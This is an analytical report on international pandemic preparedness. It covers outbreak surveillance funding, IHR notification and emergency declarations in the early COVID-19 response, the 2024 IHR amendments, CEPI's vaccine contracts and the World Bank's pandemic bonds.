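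Some state and city governments have joined GOARN since the withdrawal. Health Policy Watch's *WHO welcomes US states to its global disease outbreaks network* lists California, Illinois, New York State and New York City, and puts total membership at more than 360. The states and cities can contribute specialists and local information, but they cannot replace the federal government's money or its authority to share national data.

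The Berlin Hub depends more on a single donor. According to Health Policy Watch's *Germany to Halve Funding for Pandemic Hub Amid Global Health Pull-back*, Germany planned to cut its contribution from €30 million to €15 million in 2026 and committed the money for only one year. Chikwe Ihekweazu, who heads WHO's emergencies programme, said EIOS could operate only at a "minimal viable level" that year. The Hub has cut back joint projects with two German research institutions and will support fewer fellowships for researchers from poorer countries. WHO did not expect to cut staff posts in the short term, and Germany's health ministry said the Hub would remain "fully functional".

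Morgan (2025) reported that the Hub had raised more than $33 million beyond the German grant and hired 53 people in three years. More than half of its workforce were consultants, academic partners or staff on loan from other institutions. This kept its own staff costs low, but the Hub could lose expertise if those institutions face their own cuts. The German cuts do not affect its programme to strengthen surveillance in Africa, which Canada and the United Kingdom fund.

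ProMED has the least secure funding. The research charity Wellcome once supported it under a five-year arrangement, but such grants end while staff and software costs continue. In *Statement on the future of ProMED*, ISID's chief executive, MacKinnon, wrote that the service needed "a new business model" and asked for unrestricted grants. ISID appealed for donations to sustain ProMED in November 2025, and its *Sustaining Trusted Global Infectious Disease Networks* renewed the request in 2026. The sums needed are probably small by the standards of global health. WHO and several other warning systems use ProMED's reports, so its closure would weaken them too.

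## Alerting under the International Health Regulations

Under the IHR, national governments and WHO share responsibility for international alerts about outbreaks. A government first decides whether an outbreak is serious enough to notify WHO. WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), as happened with Ebola in May 2026.

### From a local report to a global alarm

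WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. Under Annex 1, local health services must be able to detect unusual levels of disease or death and report them upward, and national officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Under Article 6, the state then has 24 hours from its assessment to notify WHO of any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

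Annex 2 is the chart that officials use to make this assessment. A case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza requires notification automatically. For other diseases that can spread quickly across borders, such as cholera and Ebola, and for outbreaks of unknown cause, officials must answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
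3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is "yes", the state must notify WHO. The threshold is fairly low, so a state that follows the rules will sometimes report outbreaks that turn out to be minor. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should still keep WHO informed under Article 8.

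When WHO asks a state to verify an unofficial report, Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply and provide the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the state refuses this offer and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. Article 11 otherwise restricts what WHO can pass on from a state's own notification until certain conditions are met, such as the Director-General declaring an emergency or WHO confirming international spread. This confidentiality reduces the harm a state risks by reporting, but other governments may have to wait for the details.

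Before declaring an emergency under Article 12, the Director-General consults the affected state and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the process continues without agreement. The state can present its case to the committee, which should include at least one expert the state has nominated, but the state cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result. Under Article 49, the Director-General makes the final decision.

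The test for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is stricter than the one for notification. A PHEIC must be an "extraordinary event" that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. After declaring one, the Director-General issues governments temporary recommendations, which are non-binding and expire after three months unless renewed.

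### Wuhan under the four questions

Annex 2 gives non-binding examples to help officials answer each question. These examples can serve as a rough test of what the authorities knew on 31 December 2019, when Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. The table compares that day with 22–23 January 2020, when the Emergency Committee first met. Most of the January details come from the statement WHO (2020) issued after the meeting.

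| Question | 31 December 2019 | 22–23 January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Probably. Seven of the 27 patients were seriously ill. | Yes. China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes. The cause was unknown, which is one of the annex's examples. | Yes. The virus was new and its source unknown. |
| Risk of international spread? | Unclear. No country had reported a related case. | Yes. Thailand, Japan and South Korea had cases, and the virus was spreading between people. |
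| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Yes, by the annex's examples. Health authorities elsewhere were already asking WHO for information. | Yes. Some places were already screening arriving travellers. |

The answers to the second and fourth questions were enough to require notification on 31 December, before anyone had established whether the disease spread between people. The fourth answer depends on a provision in the annex that treats requests for information from foreign officials or international media as a sign that restrictions may follow. The leak of Wuhan's notices drew such requests and so helped make the outbreak notifiable.

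Seven serious cases with no known cause probably also warrant a yes to the first question, and Zhang Jixian had already reported the family cluster to the district disease control centre. Chinese officials would therefore have had a weak defence if they had replied that the examples are only guidance and that 27 cases of pneumonia are few for a large city in winter.

If the time limits ran from Wuhan's first notice on 30 December, the 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification ended on 2 January. China briefed WHO on 3 January, after WHO had asked for information. By that count China was only about a day late, though the delay was longer if counted from Zhang's report on 27 December. Meeting the time limits would not have prevented most of January's delays.

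### January 2020

WHO's members asked the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review how the world had handled COVID-19. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the early weeks from published studies, interviews and WHO's internal documents. WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January. In this chronology, it made the formal request for verification under Article 10 on 3 January, though other accounts treat the first message as that request. At a briefing on 3 January, Chinese officials described 44 cases. On 5 January, WHO alerted all governments through its IHR information system and published its first outbreak notice.

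Governments therefore had an official warning within a week of Wuhan's first notice, but details came slowly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence became public until 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. WHO's first team reached Wuhan on 20 January, the day Chinese experts said on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers.

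WHO had warned that the virus might spread between people and had recommended precautions for health workers. The Independent Panel thought WHO could have gone further by telling countries to assume that the virus was spreading this way unless evidence showed otherwise. WHO's practice was to base its advice on the balance of existing evidence, which left other countries dependent on how quickly China investigated and disclosed the facts.

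The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January, disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, and advised that it was not. After Wuhan announced new containment measures, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the committee to meet again the next day. Chinese officials told the committee that infections in Wuhan had reached a fourth generation, meaning that the virus had passed from person to person several times. A preliminary estimate was that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others.

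Several members still thought it was too early for a declaration, partly because of its "restrictive and binary nature", which allowed nothing between no alert and a global emergency. The committee offered to meet again in about ten days and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The Independent Panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the first meeting. Tedros could have declared one without the committee's support, but did not.

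Tedros then travelled to China. The committee met again on 30 January and this time agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). Tedros declared it one that day, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee wanted governments to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China", according to its advice as reproduced by Rīga Stradiņš University. That wording suggests its members knew a declaration could look like a punishment.

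### Was February lost?

When the committee recommended the declaration, it said that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. The Independent Panel found that only a minority of countries began comprehensive measures at that point, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case. Many others waited until March. By 11 March, when WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, countries had reported 118,000 cases.

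The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two reasons. Most governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it. And while the consequences of the virus were uncertain, waiting seemed less damaging than acting.

The alarm came late. The Independent Panel's summary describes the IHR's procedures for notification and declaration as "much too slow". The eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration mattered because the outbreak was growing quickly. China's confirmed cases rose from 557 at the time of that meeting to 20,471 by 4 February, though some of the increase probably reflects better testing.

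But the delay after the declaration was longer. WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later, and many governments did little for most of that time. Governments that did not act on 30 January, when China had reported about 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases, would probably not have acted on the weaker evidence available on 22 January. An earlier declaration would mainly have helped governments that were prepared to respond to one.

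Some countries were prepared for COVID-19, including several in Asia whose governments had set up clear chains of command after SARS. The Independent Panel studied 28 countries and identified six that tried to contain the virus aggressively: China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. It found that countries that recognized the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. The five outside China had received the same international alarm as everyone else, which is good evidence that governments could act on it. The comparison is limited because the Panel chose countries partly for their especially high or low death rates, and it acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight.

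The design of the alert system also contributed to the inaction. The Globe and Mail's *February, 2020* quotes the verdict that the system was "too slow – and too meek". Many people did not understand that a PHEIC was WHO's highest alert, and during February they increasingly pressed WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term the IHR did not then define. More governments acted after WHO used the term on 11 March, but it is hard to attribute this to the word itself, since by then many of them had widespread infections at home or hospitals filling with patients.

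Governments also had limited information about their own outbreaks. Outside China, testing at first covered only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan, so it found mostly imported cases and made local spread look rarer than it was. Shortages would also have kept some governments from following WHO's advice fully. In early February Tedros warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits.

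The evidence supports the claim that most countries wasted February. The Independent Panel also argues in its summary that aggressive containment that month could have prevented the pandemic, but this is less certain. People with SARS became infectious only several days after their symptoms began, so screening and isolation could stop its spread. COVID-19 could spread from people who felt well, and containing it worldwide would have required nearly every country with undetected cases to act at about the same time.

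### The cost of reporting an outbreak

Travel restrictions like those of early 2020 give countries a reason not to report outbreaks, because the reporting country is harmed by the restrictions while much of the benefit of its warning goes to other countries. Yet under the fourth question in Annex 2, likely travel or trade restrictions count as a reason to notify WHO, so a government may have to report an outbreak partly because it expects other countries to close their borders.

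Article 43 allows states to take stricter measures than WHO recommends. The measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally inform WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons. WHO can ask the state to reconsider. The affected country can ask for consultations, but the article provides no penalty for states that keep unjustified restrictions and no compensation for the country that reported the outbreak.

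Confidential notification is meant to make reporting less damaging to countries, but it works only while the news stays private, and Wuhan's notices leaked almost immediately.

A more precautionary WHO could make the incentive problem worse. If WHO told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people, more of them would probably close their borders, and the next government to find such a virus would have a stronger reason not to report it. The Independent Panel's proposal may still be right, because a late warning can do far more harm than an unnecessary travel ban. But it would work better if countries that reported early could expect help.

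### The 2024 amendments

WHO's members reopened the IHR in 2022 in response to COVID-19, according to *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), a brief by the health policy organization KFF. They negotiated the changes alongside the Pandemic Agreement and adopted them on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

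- It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better-coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

The Director-General first determines that an event is a PHEIC and then decides, through the same procedure, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The definition gives legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which caused confusion in 2020, and lets the Director-General act on a high risk before the harm has occurred. Under this definition, Tedros could arguably have declared a pandemic emergency on 30 January 2020, when the virus had reached 18 countries outside China, whereas waiting for proof of wide spread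 might have delayed the declaration until March.

In January 2020, the committee asked for a level below a PHEIC, but the new level, the pandemic emergency, is above a PHEIC. During the negotiations, states rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that did not amount to a PHEIC. A future committee with incomplete evidence will therefore still have to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing.

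The higher level also adds few powers, because most of the amended rules on sharing information, issuing recommendations and improving access to medical supplies apply to every PHEIC.

Some of the less prominent changes are more directly relevant to what happened in Wuhan. WHO's text now lists clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must test against the four questions. In Article 8, "may" has become "should", so states are more strongly expected to consult WHO when they are unsure. Similarly, under Article 10, WHO previously could share information about a serious risk when a state refused its help, and now it should.

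The amendments do little about travel restrictions. The Director-General can now help arrange consultations between an affected country and one that has restricted travel, but still cannot order a government to lift its restrictions. The new committee of states for the IHR is "non-punitive" under its mandate.

### The states that rejected the amendments

Amendments to the IHR bind a state automatically unless it rejects them or enters a reservation before a deadline. For the latest amendments, that deadline was 19 July 2025 for most states. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from December 2025 or later, lists the amendments as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States remained under the version amended in 2022. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia,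 which had rejected the 2022 changes, had until 19 March 2026 to decide.

The US health department (HHS) announced on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, that the United States rejected the amendments (*The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that they invited "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" of the kind seen during COVID-19 (*U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*, by the advocacy group C-Fam). Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that the amendments threatened the country's right to set its own health policy (*USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, 9colonne). Tedros replied that the decision was based on "inaccuracies" and that the United States had helped to negotiate the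 text (*US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on Inaccuracies*, Health Policy Watch).

The objection about censorship has some basis in the text. Annex 1 now requires states to develop the capacity for "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation". A government could use this to justify restricting speech. But the duty falls on national authorities and gives WHO no power over what people publish.

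The sovereignty objection is weaker where it concerns lockdowns or border closures. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that the Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding in an emergency. The amendments do create some legal duties, such as designating a national authority to coordinate the IHR. A government may reasonably object to those duties, but they are much more modest than control over national health policy.

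New Zealand's ministers gave different reasons for the country's rejection. *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* (McLennan, 2026) reports that Health Minister Simeon Brown said the country had not finished its domestic processes. Foreign Minister Winston Peters told Chris Lynch Media that health decisions should come "from Wellington, not Geneva" (*Government rejects WHO pandemic rule changes*). Brown's reason did not require a rejection, because Article 59 lets a state take up to 12 more months to adjust its laws.

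Slovakia considered asking for that extra time but decided against it. On 11 March 2026, its government chose to reject the amendments, citing possible conflicts with human rights and the constitution, according to TASR's *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision* (2026).

States that reject the amendments remain bound by earlier versions of the IHR, including the four questions and the 24-hour rule, so the basic alert system still covers them. The political disagreement continued on 12 October 2026, when the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained.

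## Vaccine research at CEPI and the WHO R&D Blueprint

An alert does more good if doctors have vaccines, treatments or diagnostic tests to use against the disease. These medical countermeasures can take years to develop, so much of the research has to happen before an outbreak. WHO and CEPI share the international part of this work for vaccines. Through its R&D Blueprint, a research strategy it runs with outside experts, WHO identifies the diseases that most need research and describes the products that would help. CEPI raises money and pays companies and universities to develop vaccines.

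CEPI and the WHO R&D Blueprint both grew out of the West African Ebola epidemic. Scientists had worked on an Ebola vaccine for more than a decade, but nobody deployed it until over a year into the epidemic, according to CEPI's *New vaccines for a safer world* (2025). It then proved nearly 100 percent effective. Companies had little reason to finish such vaccines sooner, because the market was small and testing was difficult.

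### What each body does

The Blueprint starts from a list of diseases that could cause an epidemic and for which countermeasures are missing or inadequate. The list leaves out influenza, tuberculosis and HIV, which have research programmes of their own. The 2018 list, which WHO (2022) describes, included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika and two coronavirus diseases, MERS and SARS. It also had an entry for "Pathogen X", a threat that no one had yet identified. WHO added COVID-19 in early 2020.

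For each disease, WHO and its experts draw up a research roadmap and, where relevant, a target product profile. The profile describes for developers what an ideal product would do, such as how quickly a vaccine should protect people. The Blueprint also helps researchers agree on how to run trials during an outbreak.

WHO's list comes with no money for developers. Funding them is the job of CEPI, which the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum launched at Davos in January 2017. By 2019 it had secured about $750 million. CEPI takes its priorities largely from WHO's list but does not fund everything on it. Zika and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever were on the 2018 list, but neither was among the priority diseases CEPI named in 2025.

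### Why neither body took both jobs

*The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea for CEPI to a meeting that WHO hosted in Oslo in October 2015. WHO wanted to keep its authority over global standards and to avoid overlapping with CEPI on scientific priorities and contact with regulators. Gavi wanted to keep its role in purchasing vaccines. CEPI was left with the work that no existing body was doing, though its founders could have placed its fund inside WHO or let it choose its own scientific priorities. In 2017 CEPI and WHO signed a memorandum on cooperation in research, regulation and emergencies.

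Institutional self-interest explains much of this, but the division also avoids a conflict of interest. If WHO had financed the vaccines it prequalifies, it would have been judging its own investments. CEPI also has to bargain with companies over money and patents, and stop funding those that fail. That would be awkward for WHO, which answers to those companies' home governments.

### One vaccine's path

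The Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine shows how work passes from one organization to another. WHO had listed MERS as a priority, and CEPI funded a MERS vaccine at the University of Oxford. The MERS vaccine used the ChAdOx1 platform, a modified adenovirus that carries genetic material from the target virus into human cells. When COVID-19 appeared, Oxford could adapt the platform to the new coronavirus instead of starting from nothing. Meanwhile, WHO wrote a target product profile for COVID-19 vaccines.

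Oxford then needed a partner that could run large trials and make the vaccine in large quantities, and it chose AstraZeneca. CEPI signed a manufacturing agreement with the company on 4 June 2020. After the trials, the vaccine needed WHO's emergency use listing, a faster alternative to prequalification, before Gavi and UNICEF could supply it to poorer countries.

The handoff from WHO's list to CEPI's funding went smoothly because it had happened years earlier. It also helped that the new virus was closely related to one already on the list. Oxford would have had much less research to build on if the virus had come from a neglected family.

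### The COVID-19 portfolio

CEPI started its first three COVID-19 vaccine programmes on 23 January 2020, 12 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. By then, 581 cases had been confirmed worldwide, and WHO's Emergency Committee was still divided over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. CEPI had its own board and money, so it did not have to wait for WHO to declare one.

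The first CEPI-supported vaccine entered human trials on 16 March, according to a CEPI briefing for Gavi. CEPI's early portfolio had nine candidates using several technologies, because it expected some to fail. It gave much of its early funding in two steps, starting with a small, fast grant and following with a larger one for candidates that looked promising. CEPI (2022) later published an outside review of 28 of its COVID-19 and earlier agreements.

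| Developer | Step 1 agreement | Step 2 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna (US) | 23 January 2020 | None listed |
| University of Hong Kong | 18 March 2020 | 4 March 2021 |
| Inovio (US) | 19 March 2020 | None listed |
| Institut Pasteur (France) | 19 March 2020 | None listed |
| Novavax (US) | 20 March 2020 | 11 May 2020 |
| Clover (China) | 9 April 2020 | 8 July 2020 |
| Biological E (India) | 21 December 2020 | None listed |

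CEPI gave Moderna nearly $1 million, while Novavax was eligible for up to $399 million, more than half of what CEPI had raised from all its donors by 2019. CEPI also paid for manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and ordered glass vials for up to 2 billion doses.

Regulators eventually licensed seven vaccines in CEPI's portfolio. Oxford/AstraZeneca's was by far the most important for poorer countries. WHO added Novavax's to its emergency use list only in December 2021. CEPI can claim some credit for Moderna's vaccine, but its $1 million grant probably made little difference to whether the vaccine succeeded.

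Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government spent billions of dollars and backed six vaccine candidates, including several that CEPI also supported. By March 2021 its contracts covered more than 1 billion doses, all for the American population. COVAX, the joint purchasing scheme that CEPI helped to found, took until January 2022 to ship about as many doses to all the countries it served. CEPI moved as early as any national funder reasonably could have, but it could not outbid a rich government once companies had promising vaccines to sell.

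The Blueprint's counterpart to this portfolio was the Solidarity trial, which WHO launched in March 2020 to test existing drugs on hospital patients. Hospitals in about 30 countries followed one simple protocol, so they could pool their results and get clearer answers than from small separate trials. By October 2020, interim results indicated that remdesivir, hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir and interferon did little or nothing to prevent deaths. Doctors needed to know this, but the trial could test only drugs that already existed.

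### The dispute over access

CEPI's money gave it a chance to bargain over who would receive the vaccines. In February 2017 its board approved a first access policy with detailed commitments on prices and intellectual property, which legal experts from WHO, Wellcome and MSF had helped develop. In December 2018 the board replaced it with a broad statement of principle and left the details to confidential guidance from CEPI's staff.

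MSF had sat on CEPI's board for its first two years. MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) argued that the new policy no longer guaranteed affordable prices and gave donors no basis for holding CEPI to account. It also complained that the board had never made sure the original policy shaped CEPI's contracts. CEPI replied that the first policy had been a barrier to many potential partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. It promised to write access terms suited to each vaccine into binding contracts.

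The board stood by its decision in March 2019. Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* quotes an MSF adviser complaining that the explanation had "zero detail". A year later MSF was "cautiously optimistic" because a board committee now reviewed the terms of every funding agreement.

If MSF is right that CEPI hardly used the strict policy, no one can know how many developers would have accepted it. Small firms that depended on CEPI might have agreed, but large vaccine makers had other options, and more once the pandemic began.

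### What the contracts secured

CEPI's Step 1 agreements put speed first. They contained some safeguards, such as information sharing and repayment in certain circumstances, but left most access terms for later. The Step 2 agreements were much stronger. Across its COVID-19 contracts, CEPI used several methods to secure doses:

- **First refusal:** developers had to offer COVAX the output that CEPI's money had made possible before selling it elsewhere.
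- **Price rules:** some companies agreed to charge poorer countries less, and others to charge the cost of production plus a set percentage.
- **Public health licence:** if a developer failed to meet its commitments, CEPI could assign the work to someone else.
- **Audit rights:** CEPI could check AstraZeneca's calculation that it was selling without profit during the pandemic.

The weakness of this design was that CEPI had its strongest rights over vaccines that arrived late or not at all. Moderna's vaccine was one of the earliest to succeed, but Moderna is not among the Step 2 agreements in the review, so those rights never applied to it. By April 2022, only one candidate with a Step 2 agreement had reached WHO's emergency list.

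Some of the reviewers' interviewees thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions at Step 1. Others argued that CEPI was right to support every promising candidate because the world needed a working vaccine on almost any terms. The second argument is persuasive for January 2020 but weaker for later grants, when CEPI had more time to negotiate and could see that wealthy governments were competing for doses.

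Halabi and colleagues, who drew on the same review, found that CEPI got its best terms from universities and small biotechnology companies. Large companies preferred deals with rich governments, which offered better returns and fewer conditions. Even under a good contract, a company could not deliver doses that its government had stopped at the border. They suggest that CEPI might sign three-way agreements with developers and their governments to settle this in advance.

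The Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine is CEPI's best evidence that its approach worked. By mid-November 2021, manufacturers had supplied 2 billion doses, about two-thirds of them to low-income and lower-middle-income countries. But just over 175 million had gone through COVAX, which means COVAX supplied at most about one in eight of the doses that poorer countries received. Many of the rest were probably Covishield, the version made in India. The right of first refusal therefore mattered less than Oxford's decision to license the vaccine widely and AstraZeneca's promise to sell it without profit.

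CEPI's share of the credit for that promise is uncertain. Halabi and colleagues write that Oxford's agreement with CEPI shaped its deal with AstraZeneca, but they also credit pressure from the university and its supporters. The evidence comes mainly from CEPI's documents and interviews with its staff and committee members, and does not include the companies' side of the negotiations.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the terms. A systematic review, *Barriers to COVID-19 Health Products in Low-and Middle-Income Countries*, found a lack of transparency about how CEPI and Gavi negotiated prices, and that the supply contracts that became public were heavily redacted. This also weakened poorer countries' bargaining position with manufacturers. In December 2023, activist groups asked CEPI to publish its pricing terms (Green 2023, *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*).

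### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI responded to the slow parts of the COVID-19 effort with the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Dawn reported the target as part of a $3.5 billion CEPI plan and said it was about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took. The G7 and G20 have endorsed the mission, and its wider version also covers treatments and tests.

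If the 100 days had started when the coronavirus sequence became public, they would have ended on 20 April 2020. Meeting the target could have prevented more than 8 million deaths, according to modelling cited by CEPI. The benefit would also have depended on how quickly vaccines were manufactured and delivered.

Work done in advance would have to account for most of the time saved. CEPI wants a library of prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. Developers could adapt these prototypes as Oxford adapted its MERS vaccine. CEPI also wants trial networks with protocols already in place, and better markers of immunity so that researchers can estimate sooner whether a vaccine works.

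According to CEPI's *2026 High-level Meeting on Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* (2026), WHO and CEPI have reorganized the Blueprint around virus families because a list of single diseases gives researchers little help with a virus nobody has seen before. WHO now has research consortia for whole families, and CEPI contributes to their roadmaps. The French research agency ANRS MIE (2026) coordinates the consortium for filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses.

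In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". The Secretariat is a temporary body that tracks the mission with funding from Wellcome and the Gates Foundation (Cullinan, 2026, *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*). Both also fund CEPI, which makes the Secretariat's unfavourable conclusion somewhat more credible.

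Vaccines are the best funded of the three kinds of countermeasure, but they still depend on a few donors. The United States closed Project NextGen, its programme for improved COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and other governments cut research budgets. CEPI estimates that its next five-year strategy will cost $3.6 billion. When Devex published *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, CEPI had secured $1.1 billion, partly by carrying over earlier funding. The plan includes access to regional factories that could make 1 to 2 billion doses, which CEPI hopes would make supplies fairer. Factories in more countries would also make a single government's export ban less damaging.

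The steepest cuts have been to treatments. The US National Institutes of Health closed its centres for discovering antiviral drugs, and companies have dropped several candidates as outbreaks faded or corporate strategies changed. Most of the remaining drugs are at an early stage. Artificial intelligence is helping researchers find and design new candidates, but the shortage is mainly in the later stages, where developers need money and patients for trials.

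Treatments would help people who fall ill before a vaccine is ready and people whom a vaccine cannot protect. A Therapeutics Development Coalition, due to launch in 2026, is supposed to share the risk of early antiviral research among funders, somewhat as CEPI does for vaccines. It has little money so far and may begin with just two virus families.

Funding for diagnostic tests is scattered among many sources, and developers struggle to obtain the patient samples they need to check that a test works. Without a test, health workers cannot reliably find cases or choose patients for vaccine trials, so a shortage of tests could also delay a vaccine. WHO launched a Global Diagnostics Coalition in 2025, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat worked with two partners to identify the main gaps. In January 2026 the Secretariat was still looking for someone to lead efforts to close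 them.

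## Financing preparation and response

Research, surveillance and field teams need money at different times. A preparedness grant can take months to approve without much harm, but surge financing has to arrive within days, because a growing outbreak quickly becomes more expensive to stop. In the first month of the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO estimated that an effective response would cost $5 million. Its estimate was $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *The devil's in the detail*, a critical review of new ways to pay for pandemic work.

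The form of the money also affects how fast it arrives and who bears the cost. Grants do not have to be repaid, but a donor must already have given the money or agree to give it. Loans can be much larger, but they add to the borrowing government's debt. Insurance can pay out much more than the premium, but only if the outbreak meets the terms of the policy. In an advance commitment, a buyer agrees to purchase a product such as a vaccine once it is ready, which gives manufacturers a reason to make it.

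### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the slow response in West Africa, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 to help the world's poorest countries during large outbreaks. Australia, Germany and Japan were the main donors. Part of their money went into a "cash window", which a steering body could spend at its discretion. Much of the rest paid the premiums for an "insurance window" worth up to $425 million.

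Of that $425 million, $320 million was in bonds. Investors bought them in July 2017 and received interest for three years. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the World Bank would keep some or all of the investors' money and pass it to affected countries. Otherwise it would repay them in full. The remaining $105 million was in contracts with the reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re, which would pay under similar conditions.

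World Bank (2017) sets out the terms of the two classes of bond. Class A, worth $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid 6.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard benchmark interest rate. Class B, worth $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases. It paid 11.1 points above LIBOR because a payout was more likely. Demand for the bonds far exceeded supply. Pension funds bought 42 percent of Class B, according to Artemis, a trade publication on this kind of investment.

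For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of the total.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had recorded at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to a calculation by AIR Worldwide, an outside firm.

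The insurance had fixed payout conditions, which were meant to spare countries the usual political bargaining over aid. The Ebola epidemic that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the country without meeting those conditions. By December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed 250, the threshold for a first payment of $45 million. But the terms also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. The second-country rule was badly suited to surge financing, since early money is best used to stop an outbreak before it crosses a border.

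The cash window had no such rule. It provided $50 million for the same epidemic, slightly more than the first insurance payment would have been, and $11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in 2018.

### What the bonds paid for COVID-19

The insurance window paid out once, for COVID-19. The table lists its main dates alongside the first payments from WHO's much smaller Contingency Fund for Emergencies. The dates the PEF received its money are from the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page.

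| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January to early February | WHO's Contingency Fund releases $8.9 million. |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency. |
| 24 March | The PEF's 12-week waiting period ends, counting from 31 December. |
| 31 March | The outbreak first meets the growth condition, though AIR Worldwide needs two more weeks of data to confirm it. |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak has met all the conditions. |
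| 24 April | The PEF receives $63.3 million from the reinsurers. |
| 27 April | The steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries. |
| 15 May | The PEF receives $132.5 million from the bonds. |
| 30 September | All the money has reached the recipients. |

The waiting period caused most of the delay, taking up 84 of the 107 days between 31 December and AIR Worldwide's report, though critics often singled out the complicated growth calculation. Even if every other condition had been met immediately, the insurance could not have paid for the response in January or February.

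The payment was also small. Only a sixth of Class A's value was at risk for a coronavirus, so the PEF could pay at most $195.84 million for COVID-19. Each country received between $1 million and $15 million, about $3 million on average. The World Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group described the funding as "small and not rapid" in *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*.

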